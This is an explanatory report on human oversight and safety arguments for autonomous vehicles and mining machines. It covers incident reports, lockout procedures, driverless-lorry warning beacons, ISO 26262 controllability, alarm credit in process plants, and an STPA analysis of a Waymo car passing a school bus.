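At shift changes, crews pass on information that the vehicle's own records may not contain. Suppose a technician finds a blocked camera washer at 5 pm and decides that the lorry can still work on dry roads. If nobody tells the night dispatcher, the lorry may go out in the rain. A written list and a short conversation help, but it is safer to enter the restriction in the dispatch software, which can then act as an interlock and block the assignment even if everyone forgets the restriction.

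### Approaching a machine that has stopped

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a near miss during the manual recovery of two autonomous haul trucks. The trucks had stopped, as the protocol required, when a communications trailer failed and they lost their connection. As two operators tried to board them, both trucks drove forward.

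A truck that stops because it has lost a signal may be ready to move as soon as the signal returns, so anyone beside it needs a way to confirm that it can't move. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the safe states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody would need to board them.

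After an autonomous truck hit an excavator at the Goonyella mine in Queensland, the state's inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart following communications outages. The chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the incident involved no equipment defects, which makes the restart procedure more important.

A lost connection also preceded an accident at the Centinela mine in Chile on 12 November 2026, when a driverless truck left the road and fell down a slope, injuring nobody. Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* (2026) reports that investigators had not established whether the lost connection caused the fall.

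### Approving a software update

A new version of the driving software can fix one error and introduce another. Developers therefore test it on simulated and recorded trips, install it on a few vehicles first and keep the old version ready to reinstall. Someone other than the programmers should decide whether it goes to the rest of the fleet. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system.

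Trying an update on a few vehicles reveals frequent errors but can miss rare ones. Suppose an update introduces a dangerous error that occurs on average once every 100,000 kilometres. Ten cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day would need 100 days to cover the 300,000 kilometres that give a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once. A fleet of 1,000 cars would encounter it about three times a day. If a company tries the update on the ten cars for only a week before the full release, it can reliably detect only much more common errors.

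Approving a fix also requires evidence that it works on the road. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in autumn 2026, after a June update meant to prevent this. A changed map or speed limit can be as dangerous as changed code and needs the same approval, as the collision at an Australian mine described below illustrates.

### Rules for safety operators

Companies that test with a safety operator usually set rules for how many people are in the vehicle, how long they work, whether they may carry a phone and how they train. The evidence for these rules is uneven, and much of it comes from experiments with ordinary drivers.

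A second person can take notes so the operator can keep watching the road, and can object if the operator picks up a phone. Uber went back to two people per vehicle after the Tempe crash, but it made other changes at the same time, so its experience does not show how much the second person contributed.

Two operators are also less independent than they seem, so adding a second prevents fewer misses than expected. If each operator misses 10 percent of dangerous errors, two independent operators would both miss only 1 percent. But if half of each operator's misses have a shared cause, such as trust in a car that has driven well all morning, both would miss about 5 percent.

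If the half-hour limit from Bainbridge's vigilance experiments applied fully to test driving, two operators would have to swap roles every 30 minutes, and limiting shift length alone would do little. Breaks probably help, but no experiment described here compares shift lengths for safety operators.

The case for a phone ban is stronger. In Zhang's collection of takeover experiments, drivers holding a device took longer to take control, and a car at 40 mph covers 24 metres in that extra time. But a ban needs enforcement, and Uber's was weak.

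Training probably works best when people practise the takeover itself. Drivers in Victor's test-track study crashed despite being given instructions, while drivers in the studies Zhang collected took over faster with practice. Courses should therefore include unexpected faults on a closed track and be repeated during the year, because skills fade.

### How mines keep people and haul trucks apart

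A loaded haul truck can weigh several hundred tonnes, so mines rely on separation more than on people's reactions. ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, defines an autonomous operating zone as a designated area where machines are authorised to work in autonomous mode. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline* reproduces the definitions. A machine in autonomous mode performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without an operator, although a person may give it a destination.

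At a typical mine, a worker who needs to drive into the zone follows an entry procedure:

1. The driver stops at the boundary and calls the control room.
2. The controller checks that the driver has the right training and that the vehicle's tracking unit works.
3. The controller permits entry to a stated area. The haulage system now tracks the vehicle and keeps the trucks clear of it.
4. The driver watches a screen that shows the trucks' planned paths.
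5. The driver reports leaving, and the controller closes the permit.

Someone on foot has no such tracking unit in many mines, so the controller may have to close a whole section to trucks first.

The separation between people and autonomous machines is never complete. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that excavators still needed an operator in the cab because no manufacturer had successfully automated loading. Water carts, graders and maintenance vehicles may also have to enter the autonomous area, and the state regulator investigated a collision involving one of these vehicles.

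An autonomous truck and a water cart collided during a night shift at an open-pit mine. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked or signposted it on the ground. The water cart's driver, coming the other way, did not know that the truck was about to turn. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries, according to PACE Today, an engineering news site.

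The regulator blamed inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The water cart had a screen that could show the trucks' paths, but its driver was unaware of the turn. A screen helps only if the driver looks at it at the right moment, and at night that means looking away from the road. A sign at the intersection would have warned the driver without this distraction. Mines could require a supervisor to confirm that the sign is in place before the control system lets trucks use a new road.

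WorkSafe WA's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia* (2015) is the state's code of practice for mobile autonomous mining, on the surface and underground. An inspector may refer to the code when issuing an improvement or prohibition notice, so it carries more weight than ordinary advice. A separate WorkSafe WA code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, covers traffic plans and haul road design.

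### Lockout before maintenance

Unlike a door interlock, lockout keeps a robot off even if someone closes the cell door and tries to restart it. It usually works like this:

1. The worker shuts the machine down and disconnects every source of energy, including compressed air and hydraulic pressure.
2. Each person working on the machine puts their own padlock on the disconnecting switch and keeps the key.
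3. They release stored energy, for instance by lowering a raised arm.
4. They try to start the machine, to confirm that it is dead.
5. Each person removes their own padlock when they have finished and are clear.

The machine can start only after the last person has left. Nobody has to remember who is inside.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths by searching the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checking each case by hand. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it struck or trapped the worker. Twenty-four of the deaths (58.5 percent) happened during maintenance. Of the 17 cases that specified the type of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

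Lockout can take longer than a short job such as clearing a jam. If clearing a jam takes one minute and lockout takes five, a worker who clears ten jams in a shift spends 50 minutes on lockout. German safety professionals named fault clearing as the task for which workers most often defeat safeguards. Making the machine jam less often would improve safety more than reminding workers again to follow the procedure.

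Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. In a 1984 case, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power. He had 15 years of experience in die casting and had completed a week of robot training three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. His training evidently did not lead him to lock out the robot, though one death is not enough to tell how often training fails.

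The share of deaths during maintenance is a lower bound, because some of the descriptions are very brief. It rose from 42 percent in the first half of the period to 73 percent in the second, but Layne notes that better record-keeping could explain the increase. The share also does not measure the risk per hour of maintenance, which would require data on working hours. For example, if maintenance took up 10 percent of the time people spent near robots, it would be about 13 times as deadly per hour as other work.

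The number of deaths is uncertain. Layne believes the count of 41 is too low because the search could have missed cases described in other words. ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics* reports an earlier count of 61 for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, also by researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Both counts came from keyword searches of the same census, so the difference probably comes from the keywords chosen and what the researchers counted as a robot.

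Later studies cover injuries more than deaths. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85 percent of which involved seven or fewer days off work. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, but they did not divide the claims by the number of robots or hours worked, and the insurance fund covers only about two thirds of Ohio's workers.

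Lockout could not have prevented all of these injuries. At least 202 of the claims involved a robot without power, and about a fifth of all claims were for strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting parts. A safeguard contributed to one injury, in which a worker reached under a guided vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel ran over his hand.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analyses US reports of severe injuries and recommends guards and sensors that can detect individual hands and fingers, as well as measures to reduce finger amputations. Suresh and colleagues put the number of robot-related cases in these reports at 77 from 2015 to 2022. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. The countries' reporting rules differ, so these totals do not show where robots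 are safer.

### Warning triangles without a driver

US rules require a lorry driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder to put out warning devices within 10 minutes. One goes about 10 feet (3 metres) from the lorry on the traffic side, one about 100 feet behind it and one about 100 feet ahead. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver must place a device 100 to 500 feet away in that direction, to warn approaching traffic before the lorry comes into view.

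A driverless lorry has nobody to set out warning triangles. Aurora and Waymo asked for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, but the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US lorry safety, refused (FMCSA, 2024). The agency objected that the request lacked monitoring controls. It also noted in its *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026) that fewer drivers responded to the beacons than to triangles in five of the eight scenarios in Aurora's own study.

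Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after receiving a temporary waiver. On 7 October 2026, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption to all companies that run Level 4 lorries and meet its conditions. The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The beacons must be amber, flash and be visible from the front and rear.
- They must switch on as soon as possible, and within five minutes at the latest.
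- The ordinary hazard lights must stay on as well.
- Companies must report crashes that involve required beacon use within five days and submit annual reports.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents US truckers, objects that the beacons may fail along with a lorry's other systems, or be hard to see if the lorry is on its side. A fleet owner quoted by CDLLife (2026) similarly notes that triangles need no power and remain visible after a total electrical failure. The April 2026 waiver required redundant power for the beacons, which protects against the loss of one supply, but a severe crash could cut both.

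FMCSA replied that triangles can also fall over, and that an injured or careless driver may place them badly or not at all. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) quotes the agency as having "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often than triangles. This lack of data is a weak defence, because the agency also needs data to conclude that beacons are at least as safe.

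Aurora's record under its waiver provides very little evidence. From October 2025 to January 2026, its 34 lorries covered more than 500,000 miles, but the beacons were on for only about 10 hours, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026). The beacons had no faults, but 10 hours without a fault are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one fault every 3.3 hours. The record also does not show how approaching drivers reacted.

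The truckers' best argument for triangles over cab-mounted beacons is warning distance, which a driver raises in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). On a straight road, a driver at 65 mph passes a triangle 100 feet behind the lorry only about one second before reaching the lorry, so a bright beacon visible from far away could well be as good. Before a blind bend, a triangle 500 feet away gives about five seconds' warning, while the bend may hide a beacon on the cab. The lorry could avoid some of these cases by not stopping near bends and crests, though a fault does not always allow this.

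The exemption also has a safety benefit, because nobody has to walk along a highway to place triangles. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations supported the exemption, while the Truck Safety Coalition called it a "hall pass" for the technology. A cargo-van driver has challenged the earlier waivers in court. On 5 October, the court refused to suspend them while it considers the case.

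### Skipped steps and routine signatures

People who know a procedure well may be the most likely to decide they can skip it. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 214* (2015) describes supervisors who wanted to make a brief inspection in a single-lane controlled area at night. They saw an empty haul truck pass through, assumed the area was clear and drove in without following the entry process. On their way out, they collided with a loaded truck travelling at about 20 km/h. The report does not describe the truck as autonomous, but a similar entry rule protects people in autonomous zones.

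Most shortcuts of this kind don't cause a crash, so the skipped step seems unnecessary. If skipping an entry call leads to a collision once in 2,000 times, a supervisor who skips it every working day could go eight years without a collision. This gradual departure from the written rule is called procedural drift. It shows up too late in accident records, but a mine can compare its entry permits with the tracking data and count the vehicles that entered without a permit.

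Inspections can lapse without anyone noticing, because a signed form looks the same whether or not the technician checked the sensor. If one vehicle in 500 has a fault, a technician who signs every form without inspecting anything will be right 99.8 percent of the time. A company can test for this by occasionally smearing a lens or loosening a bracket before an inspection and counting how many of these faults the technicians find. Someone must remove the fault before the vehicle leaves.

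Safety devices need checks too. In July 2026, the mining company Impala Platinum halted its operations at Rustenburg in South Africa, where 51,500 people work, after two fatal locomotive accidents. Daily Maverick's *Implats suspends Rustenburg operations after two fatal locomotive accidents* (2026) reports that the underground locomotives had sensors meant to cut the drive when two locomotives come close together. In the second accident, a locomotive still hit a stationary one while a crew was putting a derailed wagon back on the track.

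The company's investigation had not yet established whether the devices were faulty or badly maintained. Dushendra Naidoo, head of safety at South Africa's Minerals Council, blamed poor maintenance or poor understanding of such systems for a wider increase in deaths involving rail-bound equipment. These deaths had fallen from eight in 2017 to two a year in 2023 and 2024, then rose to six in 2025, with four more by late July 2026. Numbers this small can rise by chance, but the case shows why a crew on the track should not treat an automatic cut-out as a substitute for closing the line.

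### Rules written for a smaller fleet

A procedure can also fail as a fleet grows, even if everyone follows it. Waymo's remote confirmations at dark traffic signals suited a small fleet but overwhelmed its staff during the San Francisco blackout. Inspections can fail in the same way. If each lorry needs a 20-minute inspection every day, a fleet of 100 requires about 33 hours of technicians' time a day. If the fleet doubles and the number of technicians doesn't, each inspection shrinks to 10 minutes, and the inspection form will not show that it was shortened.

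Aurora expects to have 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026). At the rate of use during its waiver, 30,000 lorries would have their beacons on for a total of about 35,000 hours a year. A beacon failure that occurs once in 1,000 hours would probably not have appeared in the 10 hours that Aurora reported, but it would occur about 35 times a year in a fleet of that size.

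FMCSA's exemption runs until October 2031, so most of that growth would happen under conditions set for a fleet of a few hundred. The agency can use the crash and annual reports to notice problems before then. Reviews at fixed points would be more dependable, for example each time the number of lorries grows tenfold, using data on beacon faults and on how passing drivers respond near bends.

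## How much safety a human override can be credited with

A company that wants to run 30,000 driverless lorries has to argue in its safety case that their risk is acceptable. If the argument relies on a person to intervene, the company must also estimate how often that person will fail. Car makers rate how easily a driver could control a fault, while chemical plants assign a failure probability to the operator who responds to an alarm.

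### How ISO 26262 credits the driver

Under ISO 26262, engineers can develop a part less rigorously if people could cope with its failure. The standard sorts hazards into four controllability classes. The last column of the table applies to a hazard that could kill someone and arises in everyday driving.

| Class | People who can usually avoid the harm | Required safety level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | None beyond ordinary quality management |
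| C1 | 99 percent or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90 percent or more | ASIL C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90 percent | ASIL D |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the definition of C2, which covers "other traffic participants" as well as drivers. A pedestrian who has time to step back can therefore improve a hazard's rating.

Engineers also rate severity up to S3 and exposure up to E4, then add both numbers to the controllability rating. The highest possible sum, 10, requires ASIL D, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. Each point below 10 lowers the requirement by one level.

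Suppose a fault in a lane-keeping motor pulls a car towards the next lane at motorway speed. The result could be fatal (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). If at least 90 percent of drivers can hold the car in its lane, the fault is rated C2 and the motor needs only ASIL C. The hardware failure rate usually allowed then rises tenfold, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If one driver in ten fails to control the fault, the rate of harm is still 10⁻⁸ per hour, because the other nine prevent the harm that the weaker hardware would otherwise cause.

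From Level 3 upwards, the controllability rating generally rises to C3 because the person in the car may be unable to control the car at all. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that engineers have to reanalyse parts that the automation inherits from an ordinary car, because those parts now face stricter requirements than they were designed to meet. For example, designers may have built a brake controller only to ASIL B because they expected a driver to notice weak braking and press harder.

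*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper from the motor maker Protean Electric, calls controllability the critical factor in setting the safety level, but finds it unclear how engineers should build the evidence for a controllability rating. The obvious way is to test drivers. If all 29 drivers in a test control the fault, engineers can be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of similar drivers could do so. Showing this for at least 99 percent takes 299 drivers, and if even one driver fails, more must be tested.

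In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, about 72 percent of supervising drivers avoided the object ahead, which would put the situation in C3 under ISO 26262. The comparison is loose, because the standard deals with faults and the test car had none. But the result suggests that a Level 2 manufacturer should not assume C2 just because someone is sitting at the wheel.

When nobody is driving, engineers can rate the machine's own fallback instead. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called transferability, with classes from T0 (a seamless switch to a backup) to T3 (no achievable fallback). To claim a class, a company would have to report the type of fault, the driving conditions, how quickly the vehicle detected the fault and began its fallback, where it stopped, and how often it succeeded.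 The class would depend on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a few successful tests would earn little credit.

The proposal also compares a vehicle's designed fallback with what the vehicle can achieve in a particular place. A lorry designed to reach the shoulder might earn T1, but only T2 in a tunnel without one. The company would then have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the lorry out of such tunnels. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a driverless-lorry developer owned by Daimler Truck. The proposal leaves the numerical thresholds for each class open, and until someone sets them, two companies could claim the same class for fallbacks of very different reliability.

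### The tenfold credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants use a simpler rule. Suppose an alarm warns an operator that a tank is overfilling, and the operator has to close a valve. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that in a well-designed system the operator typically fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. A plant may achieve 1 in 100 at best, and only if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing how well they work.

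An alarm and its operator can therefore reduce a risk by a factor of up to 10 without much formality. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims more has to treat the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve together as a safety instrumented system, which brings in a much stricter standard. For these safety alarms, HSE reproduces conditions from an industry guide:

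- The alarm is independent of the system that normally controls the process.
- The operator has a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and has trained in it.
- The alarm stands out from all others, has the highest priority and stays visible while it is active.
- The company states how much work the operator has and how well the operator should perform, and verifies both.

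The operator also needs enough time to carry out the response before the situation escalates, as HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds.

The credit for a human override has to cover the whole chain from sensor to valve. If the sensor and alarm fail in 1 percent of cases, the operator in 10 percent and the valve in 2 percent, the chain fails in about 12.7 percent, and the risk falls by a factor of only about 8. Even a sensor, alarm and valve that never failed would raise that factor only to 10, because the operator would still fail in 10 percent of cases.

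This limit bears on whether an alarm with its own sensors, a dedicated panel and highly reliable electronics deserves more credit, a dispute that the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) describes. Many designers are uncomfortable giving it more, and they have good reason to be unless the better panel also makes the operator more reliable.

Companies have not agreed on a figure either. AIChE's *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some gave alarms no credit while others allowed a factor of 100. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the operator's response works 90 percent of the time. The tenfold credit is best understood as a planning convention that limits optimistic designers, since nobody derived it from a rate measured at each plant.

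When applied to road vehicles, the convention treats Level 3 and Level 2 very differently. A Level 3 takeover request resembles a safety alarm because it is hard to miss and always calls for the same response. It is less independent than a safety alarm, however, because the system that has been driving also has to detect when the driver must take over. The driver may have ten seconds to respond, whereas a control-room operator often has minutes, and no employer verifies the driver's training or workload. A tenfold risk reduction therefore looks like the upper limit of the credit a takeover request can be given.

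A Level 2 driver who has to notice an error without a prompt would get no credit under this convention, because there is no alarm to answer. Such drivers plainly catch many errors, but a manufacturer cannot use the chemical industry's figure of 1 in 10 for them. It has to measure how often its own drivers miss the errors its system makes.

### From failed interventions to kilometres

The basic calculation multiplies how often someone has to intervene by the chance that they fail. Suppose a car needs an intervention once in 10,000 kilometres and would cause harm each time without one. If the person fails one time in ten, harm occurs once in 100,000 kilometres.

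If the target is one harmful event in 10 million kilometres, the person may fail no more than once in 1,000 interventions. That is ten times better than HSE's best figure for operators in a well-run plant. The alternative is to improve the machine so that it needs help less often.

| Person fails | Harm if the car needs help every 10,000 km | How rarely the car may need help to meet the target |
|---|---|---|
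| 1 time in 10 | Every 100,000 km | Every 1 million km |
| 1 time in 100 | Every 1 million km | Every 100,000 km |
| 1 time in 1,000 | Every 10 million km | Every 10,000 km |

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would also be very hard to prove. A company would need almost 3,000 necessary interventions in a row without a failure to show it with 95 percent confidence. If an intervention is needed once every 10,000 kilometres, that would take about 30 million kilometres of driving with no changes to the software.

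The table leaves out harm from unnecessary interventions. If a driver takes over needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres and one in 10,000 of these takeovers leads to a crash, there will be one crash every 10 million kilometres. That is already as many crashes as the target allows, even if the driver handles every necessary intervention perfectly.

A company also can't assume that the person's failure rate will stay the same as the machine improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that a supervisor's ability varies nonlinearly with how often the automation fails, so the job becomes harder as the system matures. Bainbridge had made a similar argument about industrial plants. If a developer measured its operators' failure rate when the car erred every 100 kilometres, it can't use that failure rate once the car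 errs every 10,000.

Koopman and Osyk argue that a safety case for road testing should show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the car's failures are of a kind people can supervise. The last requirement can rule out some software altogether. An operator can catch a car that drifts slowly out of its lane, but even a very attentive one could not catch a car that swerves into a lorry within half a second.

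### When fog defeats both the machine and the person

Multiplying the machine's average failure rate by the person's gives the rate at which both fail only if the person is as reliable when the machine fails as at other times. Fog breaks this assumption because it impairs both the person and the machine.

Suppose a fleet covers 10 million kilometres, 1 percent of them in fog, and needs 1,000 interventions. The person fails in 2 percent of interventions in clear weather and 60 percent in fog. Averaged over all the kilometres, the failure rate is about 2.6 percent, which suggests 26 harmful events. But if half of the interventions are needed in fog, the calculation looks like this:

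- In clear weather, 500 interventions × 2 percent = 10 harmful events.
- In fog, 500 interventions × 60 percent = 300 harmful events.

The total is 310, about 12 times the estimate from averages. A developer has to use the person's failure rate in the situations where the machine fails, and probably few experiments have tested those situations.

An unexpected event can also make the software and the driver fail together. An overturned lorry across a motorway may look unlike anything in the software's training data, and no driver expects to find one there either. The beta-factor model corrects for failures with a shared cause in duplicate parts, but its usual values come from equipment such as valves and cannot be applied to a driver and a computer.

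Shared failures don't always cause most of the risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulates a car whose perception can miss a hazard and whose driving policy, the software that chooses the car's actions, can respond wrongly. The policy was more likely to fail after a missed detection, but the two rarely failed on the same hazard. Most of the risk came from hazards that the car detected correctly and then mishandled.

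That result depends on the chosen inputs. In some of the simulations, perception missed one hazard in 10,000, and the policy mishandled one in 100,000 of those it received correctly. Failures of both perception and policy are rarer than the policy's own errors only if the car handles more than nine in ten of the hazards it fails to perceive properly. A person who takes over in fog may not handle that many.

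### A wrong answer about a school bus

A failure probability does not show why someone would fail. In the MIT thesis *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thornberry (2014) argues that the label "human error" explains little about accidents and does not help make people's control of a system safer.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe commands and the missing or misleading information behind them. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the handbook's four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modelling who controls what, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out how each could occur.

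NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of how a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car, which had nobody on board, came from the opposite direction and stopped. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a worker answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, and nobody was hurt.

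The worker was in Novi, Michigan, so the overseas staff whom Senator Markey criticised did not make the mistake. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, so the following analysis shows what an analyst using STPA would look for and gives only possible explanations.

The loss is an injury to a child, and the hazard is a car moving past a bus while children may be crossing. The car must therefore stay stopped while the signals are active.

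**Control structure.** The worker controls the car only by answering the question, while the car's software chooses the path and operates the brakes. The worker gets feedback from the question and the camera images, and uses it to form a belief about the bus. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) calls this belief the controller's process model.

STPA considers four ways a command can be an unsafe control action. Here the command is the answer "No", which releases the car.

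| How the command is unsafe | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| The worker does not give it when needed | The signals are off, but the car stays in the lane and blocks an ambulance |
| The worker gives it when it causes a hazard | The signals are active and the car passes the bus |
| The worker gives it too early or too late | The answer fits the picture the worker saw, but the bus driver switches on the signals before the car moves |
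| It applies for too long or ends too soon | The car still relies on the answer when the bus stops again further on |

The car in Austin received the command in the second row.

The worker's belief may have been wrong because the information was poor. A still picture can catch a flashing light between flashes, and a stop arm can be hard to see in a small image. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2017) lists delayed, missing and inaccurate feedback among the causes an analyst should check.

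Four other vehicles passed the bus after the car stopped and before the worker answered, which may also have misled the worker into thinking the bus's signals were off. The wording of the question is another possible cause. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and "No" to either releases the car. A worker who was unsure about the type of bus would give the same answer as one who had seen that the lights were off.

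Each of these causes suggests a remedy. Waymo could ask about the bus and the signals separately, show a video loop long enough to include several flashes, and let each answer expire after a few seconds. It could also require a second worker to agree before a car drives past a bus that its software still rates as likely to be loading. More training would help less if the image does not show the stop arm.

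STPA identifies such weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often they lead to harm, so it can't replace the calculation in kilometres, though analysts can combine the two. *UniSTPA* (2025) mentions a method by Liao and colleagues that uses STPA to find the factors behind drivers' errors in Level 3 takeovers, then uses those factors to estimate how reliable the drivers are. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes a related approach that adds a model of what the operator knows and intends. For the school-bus question, such a model would distinguish a worker who cannot see the stop arm from one who sees it and presses the wrong button.

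### What a UL 4600 safety case has to include

UL 4600 (UL, 2023) is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, published by the US safety organisation UL. It assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision, and excludes from its scope any credit for a human driver, safety operator or remote driver. A company therefore can't satisfy the standard by arguing that a person will catch the software's mistakes.

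The safety case still covers people in other roles. The company must identify what technicians, inspectors, cargo handlers, passengers and pedestrians contribute, including how they might create risk by mistake or on purpose. If the company assumes that someone cleans the lidar every morning, it must state that assumption in the safety case. The standard does not specify how to ensure the technician does this properly, and a training certificate counts only to the extent that it is objective evidence of ability.

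UL illustrates the boundary with a vehicle that is supposed to give its driver 10 seconds' warning before handing over control.

| Issue | Does UL 4600 cover it? |
|---|---|
| The vehicle hands over after less than 10 seconds | Yes |
| A defect disables the brake pedal when the driver tries to take over | Yes |
| Ten seconds is too short for this driver | No |
| The driver is unqualified or sitting in the wrong position | No |

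A vehicle could therefore meet UL 4600 and still hand control to someone who cannot handle the situation. The manufacturer of a Level 3 car needs a separate argument, with human-factors evidence, for everything in the last two rows.

Remote driving has a similar boundary. The scope covers whether the vehicle responds correctly to remote commands, but not whether the remote driver drives safely. Remote assistance is less clear, because a worker who answers a question about a school bus is not driving. The safest reading is that the company must list the worker's answer as a human contribution and show that the vehicle remains acceptably safe when the answer is wrong.

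The UN's new global technical regulation requires the safety case to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It leaves the manufacturer to justify a target, such as one harmful event in 10 million kilometres.

### Should the safety argument count on people at all?

Those who would give human help no credit in the safety argument first object that the credit lets a less safe machine meet the target. Suppose one developer builds a car that needs help to avoid causing harm once every million kilometres, and claims that its remote staff reduce the harm tenfold. Another builds a car that would cause harm only once in 10 million kilometres without help, and employs the same staff as an extra safeguard. Both cars meet the target on paper. If a blackout cuts off the staff, the first car becomes ten times as dangerous, while the second still meets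 the target.

Brettin and colleagues apply this reasoning to remote operation by requiring the vehicle to stop acceptably without its data link. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue more broadly, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, that industry safety standards still carry assumptions from human-supervised driving. Besides responding to faults, a human driver notices smoke, a child's shout or a loose load. A safety case that only removes the driver from the fault analysis could miss these other hazards.

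The opposing view is that a fallible person is usually better than nobody. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an undated blog post, accepts that testing puts the public at risk and that nobody expects safety operators to be perfect. It compares them with adults who supervise teenagers learning to drive, and asks how much risk society should tolerate. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a statistical argument, using the example of laboratory researchers and AI assistants. If a researcher detects 80 percent of hazards and an assistant detects 70 percent, together they miss 6 percent, provided their errors are independent.

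A human override adds less safety when the human and the automated system tend to make the same errors, as with two safety operators in one vehicle. The gain for a particular vehicle cannot be calculated until someone has measured how much those errors overlap.

The safety credit also depends on what the person can do. Someone who can only stop a vehicle will rarely make it more dangerous, provided that it stops in a reasonable place. A worker who can release a stopped vehicle may cause harm that waiting would have avoided. Suppose workers review 1,000 cases in which a car has stopped for a bus with active signals. If the software decided alone and was wrong 5 percent of the time, 50 cars would pass illegally. If the workers are wrong 1 percent of the time, 10 would. If every car waited until the bus drove away, none would, though there would be some delay. The workers therefore reduce the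 risk compared with letting the software decide, but increase it compared with waiting.

If a safety argument gives people no credit, a company has less reason to pay for clearer takeover requests or better working conditions for remote staff, because neither would improve the argument. Removing the operator also shifts responsibility to the people who design the system. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* notes that safety engineers then become more directly responsible for operational decisions, such as whether to brake for an uncertain object.

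For driverless vehicles, the case for giving human override no safety credit is stronger. The developer can still employ remote staff and benefit from them, but the vehicle will not be unacceptably dangerous without them. This policy is impossible for a Level 2 car or a prototype with a safety operator, because neither was meant to be safe enough alone. The safety argument for these vehicles has to include the person, whose failure rate should be measured on realistic errors. Without strong evidence, a developer should assume that the person reduces risk by a factor of ten at most.

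The developer then has to check the assumed operator failure rate in service. Suppose it claimed that operators fail in one of every ten necessary interventions, and they fail in 10 of the first 50. If the claim were true, 10 or more failures would occur only about 2.5 percent of the time. The developer should withdraw the credit and restrict the vehicles until it knows why the operators are failing.
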